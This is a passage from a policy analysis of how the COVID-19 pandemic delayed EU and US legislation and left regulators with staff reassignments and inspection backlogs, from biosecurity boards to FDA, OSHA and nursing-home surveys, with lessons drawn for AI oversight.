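| Delayed into 2021 | 9 |
| Partly adopted, partly brought forward, or replaced by a temporary scheme | 3 |
| Dropped | 0 |

The Commission had already completed 23 initiatives, and it delayed 29 of the other 71, or 41 percent. Where it gave a new quarter, the planned delay was at most six months. Its AI proposal moved by only three months, from the end of 2020 to early 2021. Some of the new dates slipped as well. The Commission moved its proposal for a common mobile phone charger from the third quarter of 2020 to early 2021, but didn't publish it until September 2021, a year late.

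The European Commission said it would keep initiatives on schedule if they were essential or supported the immediate recovery. It would delay others to learn from the crisis and allow proper consultation, and it extended some consultations by up to six weeks. The Commission's April draft, *Annex I* (2020), gives reasons for individual initiatives. Officials called the common charger "not essential for Commission priorities and not directly linked to COVID-19" and considered a new forest strategy important but not time critical.

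The draft also called the Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms, perhaps less urgent because it was "a regulatory initiative", and officials thought it could wait until 2021. Six weeks later the Commission kept the original date and listed the Act among the initiatives that were essential or supported the recovery. It proposed the Act in December 2020, and the Act became law in October 2022. People can evidently disagree about whether a law is closely related to a crisis, so supporters of an AI law could try to argue that theirs is.

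Aclima's *Full list of delayed European Green Deal initiatives* (2020) quotes a draft in which the Commission planned to revise its schedule "to free up capacity" for urgent COVID-19 files. Staff time was clearly part of the reason for the delays, but it didn't explain all of them. The draft linked the delay of some climate initiatives to the postponement of that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. It also noted that officials had originally intended the strategy on adapting to climate change for 2021.

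### State legislatures that stopped meeting

Most American state legislatures meet for only part of the year, often starting in January, so the first wave of COVID-19 reached many of them mid-session. Ballotpedia's *Changes to state legislative session dates in response to the coronavirus (COVID-19)* shows that 27 suspended all or part of their work and two more ended their sessions early. Vermont's suspension lasted 11 days and Nebraska's about four months. Connecticut's legislature never resumed its regular session because the state constitution required the session to end on 6 May.

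Many bills died as a result. In Kansas, 13 of the 1,152 bills under consideration became law, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2020* (2020). California's legislature passed fewer than 428 bills, which IVN (2020) reported as the lowest number since at least 1967 and 63 percent below the average for this century.

Lack of attention was only one of several reasons that bills were dropped. When Colorado's lawmakers returned from a 73-day recess, they had to cut $3.3 billion from the state budget. They spent much of their first week back removing bills that could wait a year or that the state could no longer afford, according to Colorado Politics (2020). Committees postponed 260 bills indefinitely that year, largely because of the pandemic.

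In Wisconsin, political choice probably mattered too. WisPolitics found that the country's nine other full-time legislatures had met on average 18 times more often than Wisconsin's since the state's governor declared a health emergency. The Assembly speaker's spokeswoman replied that seven of those nine states have annual budgets, which require more sittings.

The states' choice of subjects partly matched the German pattern. States enacted 127 immigration laws in 2020, down from 181 in 2019, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Enacted Immigration Legislation Decreased by 30% in 2020 Compared to 2019*. The Guttmacher Institute (2020) found that states also enacted about half as many provisions on reproductive health as the year before. Voting rules were urgent because a national election was coming, and the Brennan Center (2020) counted 29 states that passed laws making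 it easier to vote, though nearly half of these bills were temporary. But in a state that passed half as many laws as usual, a 30 percent fall in immigration laws would have raised immigration's share of the total, so these counts do not prove that legislators neglected immigration more than other subjects.

In New York, the volume of legislation recovered within a year. The state's two chambers normally agree on 600 to 900 bills in a session, according to NYPIRG (2020), a public interest group. They agreed on 413 in 2020 and 892 in 2021 (Bay News 9, *Legislative productivity gets back on track in Albany*, 2021). The average for the two years, about 650, is within the normal range, so the legislature may have made up part of its loss, though the totals do not show whether the same bills came back.

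### Privacy bills that would have failed anyway

Of the proposals that stalled, consumer privacy bills are probably the most similar to AI legislation. They are technical, and many of the companies they affect also develop or use AI. The bills would typically let people see the data that companies hold about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. In early 2020, the law blog Byte Back (2020) was tracking such bills in 17 states, and none of those states passed a comprehensive law that year.

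It would be easy to blame the pandemic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *State Consumer Privacy Law Round-Up* (2020), by an American law firm, gives the dates on which several bills stalled. Comparing them with the dates of the suspensions shows that some bills were already in trouble:

| State | What happened to the bill or bills | State of the session | Likely effect of the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
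| Rhode Island | A committee shelved it for study on 3 March | Suspended from 16 March | None |
| New Hampshire | Legislators sent it for further study on 11 March | Suspended from 14 March | Little or none |
| Washington | The two chambers disagreed about enforcement | No change | None |
| Florida | Legislators withdrew two bills on 14 March | No change | Probably little |
| Hawaii | Legislators cancelled a hearing due on 17 March | Suspended from 17 March | Strong |
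| Wisconsin | Three bills lapsed on 1 April | Few meetings | Unclear |
| New York | Two bills made no progress | Suspended from 2 April | Unclear |

The Washington Privacy Act is the clearest case of a bill that would have failed anyway. The Insights Association (2020), an industry group that lobbied on the bill, reported that legislators had settled the previous year's dispute over facial recognition but then failed to agree on a private right of action, which would have let individuals sue companies for violations instead of leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general. More legislative time did not resolve the disagreement. The act failed again in 2021, and its sponsor introduced it for a fourth consecutive session in January 2022, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2022).

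Most privacy bills fail even in a good year. Shared Assessments (2021), citing IAPP figures, gives 16 state bills in 2019, 25 in 2020 and 29 in 2021. None of the 2019 bills became a comprehensive law. Two of the 2021 bills did, and the IAPP's *Privacy patchwork* (2021) names the private right of action as by far the largest point of dispute. At the 2021 success rate, the 25 bills of 2020 would have produced

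25 × 2/29 ≈ 1.7 laws

At the combined rate for 2019 and 2021, the figure is 25 × 2/45, or about 1.1. The pandemic therefore probably cost one or two privacy laws at most. If each bill had the same independent chance of passing, even the higher rate would give about a one in six chance of no laws at all in a normal year:

(1 − 2/29)²⁵ ≈ 0.17

Two new laws did pass in 2020. One was Washington's law on government use of facial recognition, which the governor signed on 31 March. It requires state and local agencies to publish an accountability report and hold at least three community meetings before they use the technology, and suppliers must allow independent tests for accuracy and bias. The legislature had passed the bill before its session ended on schedule in mid-March, when the emergency had hardly begun to take up legislators' time, so the law is a weaker counterexample than it looks.

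California's success is more impressive, because its voters created a new privacy regulator in 2020, the year its legislature passed the fewest bills in half a century. Campaigners wanted a ballot measure to strengthen the state's existing privacy law and create an agency to enforce it. They needed 623,212 valid signatures but aimed for about a million because they expected officials to reject many. They had about 500,000 in early March, before the governor's stay-at-home order made collecting more much harder. They had submitted 900,000 by 4 May, and voters approved the measure in November (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020). The campaign did not need legislative time, but it benefited from having collected so many signatures before the lockdown.

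Privacy legislation soon recovered elsewhere. Virginia's legislators carried a bill over from 2020, set up a committee to study the subject, and passed a privacy law in February 2021. Colorado followed that year. Two more states passed comprehensive laws in 2022, seven in 2023 and seven in 2024, according to Fazlioglu's *US State Privacy Laws Overview*. Interest in privacy was growing before the pandemic, so the increase does not prove a rebound, but it suggests that a field with many active sponsors in different states can lose most of a legislative year without losing momentum.

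## Expert staff: reassignment from routine oversight to the emergency

The Czech parliament coped with the pandemic partly by meeting more often. An agency that depends on specialists can't add capacity as easily, because nobody can train a virologist in a few weeks. In an emergency, it has to reassign specialists from other work, including oversight.

### Who goes first and what stays behind

Managers look first for people who already have the right skills. Policy areas close to the crisis gained attention in the German parliament, but closeness draws staff away from routine oversight, because a pandemic response needs the people who oversee biological research or approve diagnostic tests. American health departments moved many of the specialists who trace the contacts of people with syphilis or HIV, since tracing COVID-19 contacts is nearly the same job. Nuclear plant inspectors were much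 less likely to be reassigned.

The decision to take experts away from oversight is often made by people who aren't responsible for that oversight. An agency head can move reviewers between offices, and a government can move officials between departments. But many advisory boards consist of part-time members who work for universities, hospitals and state laboratories. When a hospital needs its infectious disease specialist full time, the board loses a member, and no official has compared the value of the two jobs.

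The remaining staff must then choose what to drop. They will usually protect work that has a legal deadline or an applicant waiting for an answer. Reviews of whether existing rules are good enough often have neither, so they are easy to postpone.

Counting the transferred staff can badly understate the loss. Suppose each safety review takes 10 hours of a virologist's time and 30 hours of other people's, and an office has 100 virologist hours and 300 other hours a month. It can finish

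min(100/10, 300/30) = 10 reviews

If the emergency takes 80 of the virologist hours, the office has lost only 20 percent of its total working time. But it can now finish

min(20/10, 300/30) = 2 reviews

which is 80 percent fewer.

Reassigned staff return when the emergency work eases, which can be long after its peak. Some never return, because their terms have expired or they have found other jobs, and their replacements need time to learn the work.

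### The biosecurity board's 25-month pause

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the US government on the safety of biological research. Much of its work concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They do this to learn which viruses could cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines, but an accident or theft could start an engineered pandemic.

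Since 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services had required an extra review before it funded work on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent, and that could probably spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness. On 23 January 2020, the day Chinese authorities closed off Wuhan, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was asked to evaluate this policy and the related rules on "dual use" research, which people could misuse to cause harm. *Charge to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* (Wolinetz, 2020) set a timetable that ran from a working group in February 2020 to a report on the policies in spring 2021.

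The board did not meet again until 28 February 2022. According to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022), its chair, Gerald Parker, said the pandemic had required members to prioritise COVID-19 research and response. The 16 voting members in 2022 included the head of paediatric infectious diseases at Vanderbilt University and the director of the special pathogens programme for New York City's public hospitals. Some members had joined since 2020, but the list broadly shows the kind of experts such a board depends on.

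The 2024 charter included in *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), puts the board's yearly cost at $147,127, plus a fifth of one official's working time. NIH, which runs the board, could hardly have saved much by stopping it. The board needed a few days from people who had none to spare. The charter requires a majority of voting members to take part for a meeting to be valid, so the board cannot formally act if half of them are unavailable.

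The 2022 meeting took place online and lasted 67 minutes, so travel restrictions do not explain the pause. A shortage of official attention may explain part of it. The health secretary appoints the members, and several terms had ended by 2022, so officials had to find successors. Parker's explanation also comes from a participant, and the minutes do not record how much time each member spent on COVID-19.

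The length of the gap proves little by itself, because the board had also gone 32 months without meeting between May 2017 and January 2020, when there was no pandemic. In 2020, however, it had a task and a timetable. The board did meet during the swine flu pandemic, in April, May and December 2009, but that outbreak was much milder than COVID-19 and probably left members with more time.

### From the restart to the rules of 2026

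When the board restarted, its task had widened to include the health department's own review process for pathogen research. *2022 Charge to the NSABB* (Tabak and Jorgenson, 2022) planned a vote on a draft report for December 2022. The board met to consider the draft on 27 January 2023, about a month late. Once its members were available, the board finished the review in about a year, after a two-year delay.

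The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023) describes the draft's 13 recommendations, which included defining more clearly which research needed review, ending some exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, and overseeing privately funded work. The board published its final report in March 2023.

In May 2024, the White House issued a policy that combined the separate rules on dual use research and enhanced pathogens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In July, the Congressional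 Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

The office missed its deadline of 2 September 2025. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reported that two advisers on the new rules had lost their posts in August. One of them, the geneticist Bryce Nickels, saw no practical reason for the delay. He described arguments inside the government about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. Britschgi suggested that a lack of focus might also be to blame, since the same White House office was responsible for AI policy and the health secretary was occupied with disputes over vaccines. If so, other issues, including AI, drew attention away from biosecurity rules even though there was no emergency.

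The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and requires an independent body to review proposals that might fall into that category. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to create the body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

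About 78 months thus passed between the board's first instructions and the policy of 2026:

| Period | Approximate length | What happened | Main cause of the time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 – February 2022 | 25 months | The board did not meet | Pandemic |
| February 2022 – March 2023 | 13 months | The board carried out its review | Ordinary work |
| March 2023 – May 2024 | 14 months | The White House wrote a policy | Ordinary policymaking |
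| May 2024 – May 2025 | 12 months | Institutions prepared for it | Planned transition |
| May 2025 – July 2026 | 14 months | A new administration replaced it | Political choice, then a missed deadline |

The pandemic directly accounts for about a third of this time. Its indirect effect may have been larger. If the board had reported in spring 2021 as planned, and the later steps had taken as long as they actually did, a new policy would have been in force by about the middle of 2023. The administration that took office in January 2025 would have inherited a working system instead of one that had not started, and might have replaced it anyway, but universities would have had about a year and a half of experience with it.

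What would have happened without the pandemic is uncertain, because the pandemic also made the subject more important. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that the 2022 review was part of a wider examination of biological risks that President Biden ordered in January 2021. Without COVID-19, the board might have reported on time to a White House with little interest in acting. The argument over whether the virus came from a laboratory also helped make the rules a political issue by 2025.

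The long delay left weak rules in place. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the health department had reviewed only three proposals under its 2017 process by September 2022. Funding agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen, but the department had never defined the phrase. One expert told GAO that some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". The number of reviews may be low because such research is rare or because agencies failed to refer it, and GAO concluded that the department could not be sure it was seeing every relevant proposal. There is no evidence that the delay led to an accident.

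The board has since shrunk from 16 voting members in February 2022 to five, according to NIH, which lists no meeting after November 2024. The board's latest task is to recommend ways to reduce the risk that AI models and other computational tools will help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including ways to test the models. That task requires people who understand both pathogens and computing, who would also be needed in a pandemic response. Among specialists in AI oversight, those who test models for biological risks are probably the most exposed to reassignment.

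The review body created by the 2026 policy has a similar weakness. Its members are to include experts in microbiology, clinical medicine, vaccines and treatments, and public health response. The policy allows research needed in a declared health emergency to be reviewed within 30 days instead of the usual 90. Reviewers could therefore receive their most urgent cases when their main employers also have the greatest need for them.

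### Medical device reviewers in the United States

At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, the emergency created far more of the work its reviewers already did. Its device centre checks medical equipment and diagnostic tests before companies can sell them. In a public health emergency, it can issue an emergency use authorisation, which lets companies sell a product with less evidence than usual.

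About a year into the pandemic, the FDA reported that the centre had issued ten times as many of these authorisations for COVID-19 as in all previous public health emergencies combined. The centre also received more than 17,000 ordinary submissions in 2020, more than in the year before. It was handling the extra work largely by setting priorities for its existing staff, which delayed some other work.

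Hatcher, writing for the legal news site JD Supra, summarised figures from two of the centre's senior officials, Jeffrey Shuren and William Maisel. More than 600 emergency submissions and preliminary requests were under review, and over 40 new ones arrived each week. In a stable queue, the average time an item spends there equals the number of items divided by the rate of arrival:

600 / 40 = 15 weeks

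This is only a rough guide, because the queue kept changing and reviewers took the most urgent products first, but it suggests that they were months away from clearing the emergency work. Managers had moved people from less busy product areas to busier ones, and staff were working nights and weekends. Congress had funded temporary employees and outside reviewers, but Shuren and Maisel still expected to miss the usual review times for some products unrelated to COVID-19.

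These figures measure the workload better than the loss of routine oversight. The centre authorised a record number of novel devices in 2020, so reassignment did not stop its ordinary work. But companies had presumably submitted many of those devices before the pandemic, and later delays would not appear in the 2020 total. It is also hard to say how many reviewers moved. In an assessment published by the FDA, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton recommended a systematic plan for allocating and tracking staff in emergencies, which suggests that the agency did not have a good one.

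The FDA also reduced its checks. To make more COVID-19 tests available, it did not object when some laboratories used tests it had not yet reviewed. It later authorised some of these tests, rejected others because of problems with their performance or data, and left others unreviewed (GAO, 2022). It began to phase out the use of unreviewed tests in November 2021. The health department's inspector general acknowledged that skipping review made tests available faster but warned that it let problematic ones reach the market (HHS OIG, 2022). The inspector general also concluded that the FDA needed contingency plans for the workload of the next emergency.

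Allowing unreviewed tests was a deliberate choice, and it may have been right when there were hardly any tests. But a shortage of reviewers makes such a choice more attractive.

The FDA has also been short of staff for reasons other than COVID-19, which leaves it with no spare people to reassign in an emergency. According to GAO, the agency oversaw 3,934 recalls of medical devices from the 2020 to the 2024 financial year and could not meet its goal of closing them within three months, which officials blamed on a lack of resources. That period runs well past the emergency, so the pandemic can explain only part of the problem.

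### Benefit staff in Britain

Reassignment also affected work that needed less specialised skills. In Britain, almost a million people applied for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, in the second half of March 2020. The Department for Work and Pensions moved about 10,000 staff, including some who normally looked for fraud and error, to process claims. The department estimated that overpayments rose from 9.4 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2019–20 to 14.5 percent in 2020–21.

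Moving staff caused only part of that 5-point rise. The department also relaxed its identity and evidence checks, partly because claimants could not attend interviews in person, and many new claimants were self-employed people whose incomes are hard to verify. The staff transfer did achieve its purpose, since most new claimants were paid on time in the worst months of the crisis.

### When reassignment does little harm

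The British department could later review many of the claims it had accepted with fewer checks, stop incorrect payments and try to recover money. Delaying such checks does limited damage, though correcting a mistake costs more than preventing one. The harm from a faulty diagnostic test is harder to undo, because people have already acted on its results.

The effect of a delay in oversight depends largely on which rules apply in the meantime. While the board was not meeting from 2020 to 2022, scientists could continue to receive money for pathogen research under the old rules. The default was more cautious when the White House missed its deadline in 2025, because NIH had already stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and had announced that it would suspend existing grants. But even this relied on staff to report the relevant projects. The molecular biologist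 Richard Ebright told Britschgi that the NIH officials responsible for virology had failed to do so, and few of the 40 experiments that NIH suspended involved viruses.

A shortage of evaluators delays an AI model's release if the developer needs a regulator's approval first. If the developer may go ahead unless the regulator objects, a model released during a shortage gets less checking or none. Requiring approval protects the public better during an emergency, but it also creates pressure to waive the rules, especially if the model could help with the response.

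Another organisation can sometimes do the displaced work. GAO began its audit of pathogen research in September 2021, five months before the biosecurity board met again, and published it nine days before the board considered its own draft. GAO interviewed ten outside experts and otherwise relied on its own staff, so the audit took far less of the experts' time than a board of such experts would. An audit is not a full substitute, however. GAO identified an undefined phrase and a secretive review process, but it did not try to settle which experiments are too dangerous to fund.

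Extra staff help most when newcomers can learn the job quickly or when qualified people are available outside government. The FDA's temporary employees and outside reviewers met both conditions to some extent, but the centre still expected delays. More money for hiring would help less where the country has few suitable people. Probably few people in the country can judge whether an AI model would help someone build a pathogen, and in a pandemic, laboratories, hospitals and vaccine companies would be trying to hire them too.

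## Inspections and enforcement: what stopped and how backlogs lasted

Regulators lost some oversight because staff were transferred to the emergency response. Many other inspectors kept their usual jobs in 2020 but could not safely enter the factories, building sites and nursing homes they were supposed to check. Agencies count these visits, so there are good figures on how far inspections fell and how slowly they recovered.

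### Drug factories without inspectors

The FDA inspects the factories that make medicines for the American market, more than half of which are abroad. It does some inspections before approving a new drug and others after a complaint or another sign of trouble. The rest are surveillance inspections, which are routine checks of factories already in operation.

In March 2020 the FDA postponed every inspection that it did not consider "mission critical". *Drug Safety*, Denigan-Macauley's (2021) testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, reports that from then until 1 October 2020 the agency carried out three foreign inspections, one each in Canada, Germany and India, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. It also reports a smaller fall in domestic inspections, from 314 between April and September 2019 to 50 in the same months of 2020, or 84 percent.

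The FDA said it reduced inspections to protect its employees, and the figures fit that explanation. Inspections fell even within the United States, where closed borders were no obstacle but investigators might catch or spread the virus. In July 2020 the agency said it would resume domestic inspections wherever infection rates allowed, but by 3 December conditions allowed routine visits in only 49 of the country's more than 3,000 counties. Abroad, where investigators also faced travel restrictions, inspections almost stopped.

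As a result, the FDA missed more than 1,000 of the surveillance inspections it had planned for the 2020 financial year, which ended on 30 September. Drug approvals hardly suffered. By October the agency had approved more than 600 applications that year, and in November its officials reported no significant effect on approval decisions. This was partly luck, because inspections for a new drug can take place months before its approval, and many had happened before the pause. Companies are also more likely to complain about a delayed approval than about a missed surveillance inspection.

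The inspections that did go ahead were probably less revealing than usual. Almost all domestic inspections had been unannounced, but the FDA began announcing all of them in advance to protect its staff and factory workers. Advance notice gives a factory time to fix or hide problems. The agency made up for some of the missed inspections with company records, product samples and European regulators' reports, but it could not accept records or samples as full replacements for a surveillance inspection.

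### From closed borders to vacant posts

The lowest annual total came in the second year of the pandemic, because the pause covered only half of the 2020 financial year. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives the number of inspections for each year:

| Financial year | Foreign | Domestic | Total | Foreign, % of 2019 | Domestic, % of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 | 100 | 100 |
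| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 | 38 | 54 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 | 6 | 44 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 | 28 | 70 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 | 64 | 64 |

At its 2019 pace, the FDA would have carried out 6,684 inspections over the next four years. It carried out 2,943, a shortfall of about 3,700, or more than two years of inspections at that pace. This somewhat overstates the loss of oversight, since the table leaves out European inspections that the FDA accepted in place of its own.

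Investigators also found fewer serious problems. About 110 of 365 inspections in 2021 led to the FDA's most serious rating, compared with about 217 of 1,671 in 2019. The share rose from 13 percent to about 30 percent because the agency was concentrating on factories it already suspected. In a normal year, routine visits to other factories would have found some of the missing cases.

The table also shows that the main cause changed. In 2022 domestic inspections were back to 70 percent of their 2019 level but foreign ones were at only 28 percent, as would be expected if travel were the main obstacle. The FDA had resumed normal domestic work in July 2021 but only began to do so abroad in March 2022. Inspections in China, which kept its strict COVID-19 controls longest, reached their lowest point in 2022, at 17 compared with 167 in 2019.

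By 2023 foreign and domestic inspections were both at 64 percent of their pre-pandemic levels. Travel restrictions could hardly have caused the same shortfall at home as abroad. FDA officials blamed a shortage of investigators. The domestic figures support that explanation, since the number of inspections fell by 43 in 2023 as investigators began to travel abroad again.

Some of the shortfall in 2023 might have occurred without the pandemic. Foreign inspections had already fallen by about 10 percent and domestic ones by 13 percent between 2016 and 2018, partly because of vacancies.

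The later figures are more useful for AI oversight, which depends less on travel. Inspections were still down by about a third in 2023, when borders were open, because there were too few trained people. An AI regulator that lost experienced evaluators could have the same trouble replacing them.

### How long a backlog takes to clear

An agency can work through a backlog only with capacity that it does not need for new work:

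time to clear = missed inspections / (yearly capacity − inspections newly due each year)

Suppose an agency has missed 1,000 inspections and can carry out 1,600 a year, close to the FDA's total before the pandemic. If it normally has 10 percent of its capacity to spare, 1,440 inspections fall due each year and 160 are left for the backlog. The time needed is

1,000 / (1,600 − 1,440) = 6.25 years

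The FDA would need more than six years to make up the inspections it missed in about six months. If it started in March 2022, when it began to resume normal foreign inspections, it would finish in mid-2028. The ten percent allowance is also generous for an agency that was already short of staff.

Vacancies can remove the spare capacity altogether. According to GAO, the FDA's main pool of drug investigators had about 230 posts, of which 20 were vacant in November 2021 and 37 in June 2024. The number of investigators at work therefore fell from about 210 to 193, or by 8 percent. If capacity in the example fell by the same proportion, it would be about 1,470 inspections a year, and the time needed would become

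1,000 / (1,470 − 1,440) ≈ 33 years

The 33-year figure is too sensitive to staffing to serve as a forecast, since a change of a few investigators would alter it greatly. The agency normally works close to its limit, so if it lost 10 percent of its capacity instead of 8, it would have none to spare and the six-year backlog would become permanent. With any larger loss, the backlog would grow.

Staff numbers also make the FDA's capacity look better than it was. From October 2021 to June 2024, the agency hired 105 investigators into the main pool and lost 105. Many of those who left were experienced, and their replacements could not immediately do the same work. Before the pandemic, officials told GAO that new investigators do not usually inspect foreign factories until they have spent two or three years at the agency.

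The backlog may itself cause investigators to leave. In its analysis, the FDA found that heavy workloads and frequent travel were among the main reasons investigators left, along with pay, insufficient training and the strain on their private lives. The agency had plans to improve pay and training, but no full plans to reduce workloads or travel, because cutting either would have meant fewer inspections in the short term.

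The pandemic also created new work. The FDA had taken action against some factories based on their records alone, and investigators later had to visit those factories to check whether they had improved. Partly for this reason, the agency expected inspections prompted by specific problems to stay above their earlier level.

The FDA avoided a permanent backlog partly by doing less in each inspection. In 2024 it planned shorter visits to some low-risk factories so that investigators could reach more sites. An agency can also drop missed inspections that no longer seem worth doing. The equation assumes that every missed inspection remains due and takes as long as before, so it gives the time an agency needs to clear its backlog without lowering its standards.

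### The factories that wait behind the backlog

Clearing a backlog can also make an agency worse at choosing what to inspect. The FDA ranks factories by how much harm a manufacturing fault could do, but it first gives priority to factories it has never inspected or has not inspected for five years. The pause in inspections pushed many more factories past the five-year limit.

Denigan-Macauley reported that the highest-risk factories outside these priority groups made up 70 percent of planned surveillance inspections in 2020 and 51 percent in 2021. If the pause had continued through 2021, GAO estimated, their share would have been 27 percent in 2022. With GAO's assumed capacity of 1,500 surveillance inspections a year, a fall from 70 to 27 percent means

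1,500 × 0.70 = 1,050 inspections

1,500 × 0.27 = 405 inspections

The agency would have been as busy as before but would have spent much less of its time on the sites its own model rated as most dangerous. Some of the overdue factories may also have been dangerous. FDA officials considered them a significant risk to drug quality but could not say how large the risk was.

In 2024, the share of the FDA's planned inspections going to relatively high-risk factories rose for the first time since the pandemic began. The agency had paused inspections four years earlier, and the backlog was still affecting which factories it chose to inspect. It expected to carry out more inspections in 2024 than in 2023, but fewer than before the pandemic. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It promised to spare inspectors, but this did not fill the existing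 vacancies.

A backlog of AI evaluations might disappear sooner than a backlog of drug factory inspections. A factory usually still exists when investigators arrive, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times in six years, leaving little reason to run the old tests. By then, people would have used the old models without those checks.

### Workplaces and nursing homes

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety in much of the United States, lost about half of its inspections just as workers were asking for more protection. The audit is the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021). Safety+Health's *DOL OIG report on OSHA* gives its main figures for 1 February to 26 October:

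| | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 20,391 | 23,447 | +15% |
| Inspections | 26,174 | about 13,000 | −50% |

These dates include about six weeks before most of the country shut down. If OSHA inspected workplaces at its usual rate until mid-March, inspections must have fallen by closer to 60 percent over the rest of the period.

According to Construction Dive, the main reason was again to reduce contact between people, but enforcement policy probably also mattered. Some states run their own workplace safety agencies, and their inspectors faced the same virus. The states issued 1,679 citations in connection with 756 complaints about COVID-19, while OSHA issued 295 in connection with 176. The comparison is imperfect because the agencies cover different workers and industries, but the difference is large enough to suggest that OSHA could have done more. *OSHA's COVID-19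 Enforcement Activities*, a later audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, concluded that OSHA's enforcement had not sufficiently protected workers from the disease.

In the German parliament, issues close to the crisis gained attention. Workplace safety was also close to the crisis, since many people caught COVID-19 at work, and it gained attention in the form of more complaints to OSHA. But OSHA did fewer inspections. Being related to a crisis can help an issue get time in a legislature, but it doesn't make it safer to send an inspector into a meatpacking plant.

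Nursing homes show how a short suspension can lead to years of late inspections. State agencies inspect the homes for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of the care. Each home is supposed to have a full inspection, known as a standard survey, at least every 15 months. CMS suspended these surveys in March 2020, partly to keep inspectors from bringing the virus into the homes.

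In their place, states made shorter visits to check infection control. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Onsite Surveys of Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that 31 percent of homes had a visit of some kind between 23 March and 30 May 2020, compared with 53 percent in the same weeks of 2019. These figures understate the loss of oversight, since the infection control visits found few problems, partly because inspectors spent less time inside and checked fewer things.

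CMS allowed states to resume standard surveys in August 2020, as soon as they had enough staff and protective equipment. Most of the backlog built up afterwards:

| Date | Share of homes with a late standard survey | Definition of late |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 8% | At least 16 months since the last one |
| May 2021 | 71% | At least 16 months since the last one |
| About 2024 | Nearly 25% | Overdue |
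| May 2026 | 13% | More than 15 months since the last one |

The first two figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the third from the Oregon television station KTVZ and the last from KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026). Their definitions differ slightly, but not enough to change the trend. In May 2021, 10,913 homes were overdue for inspection. The share of homes overdue ranged from 22 percent in one state to 96 percent in another, so local conditions mattered as well as the federal suspension.

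Skinner and Stevenson studied the delays across state agencies and trace their start to policy changes during the pandemic. Staff shortages then kept the backlog from clearing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing home inspection staff troubles increasing* describes a Senate investigation that found at least half of inspector posts vacant in nine states, including Kentucky (83 percent) and Alabama (80 percent). In its summary, *Uninspected and Neglected*, the Senate Special Committee on Aging also blamed high turnover and flat federal funding.

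Six years after the suspension, about one home in eight was still overdue for inspection, and 3 percent had not had a standard survey since before January 2024. The pandemic can no longer explain most of this. KFF cites staff shortages and relaxed oversight, and the Trump administration had told states to prioritize complaint inspections over routine ones. But News From The States reported that a New Jersey health official still listed the pandemic's lingering effects among the reasons for late inspections, along with staffing and interruptions to federal funding.

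On 8 September 2026, CMS began a new national inspection system that allows shorter surveys of homes with good records, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS)*. Like the FDA's short visits to low-risk factories, this could free inspectors for more dangerous places. It could also shrink the backlog without restoring the amount of checking that homes received in 2019.

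### Pollution rules relaxed on purpose

On 26 March 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it did not generally expect to seek penalties from companies that missed routine pollution monitoring or reporting because of COVID-19. The policy applied from 13 March to 31 August. Companies had to document how the pandemic had stopped them from complying, and the legal limits on emissions remained in force.

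The EPA had a practical reason for the policy, since laboratories had closed and technicians were ill or could not travel. But it could have considered each company's excuse afterwards instead of announcing its approach in advance. Once the EPA had said that missing data would probably bring no penalty, a company might reasonably have concluded that it was less likely to get caught polluting.

In *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), the economists Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson compared pollution in counties that had many industrial sites required to report toxic releases and counties that had few, before and after the EPA announced its policy. Pollution rose by about 12 percent in the counties with many sites relative to those with few. They attribute the difference to the policy.

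Persico and Johnson's method removes the effect of national trends, such as the fall in traffic, if those trends affected both groups of counties equally. That is a strong assumption for the spring of 2020, when factories, offices and roads emptied at different rates in different places. They also estimated that the policy raised COVID-19 cases by 53 percent. Such a large effect from a modest rise in pollution suggests that the two groups also differed in some other way. The study is reasonable evidence that relaxed enforcement increased pollution, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

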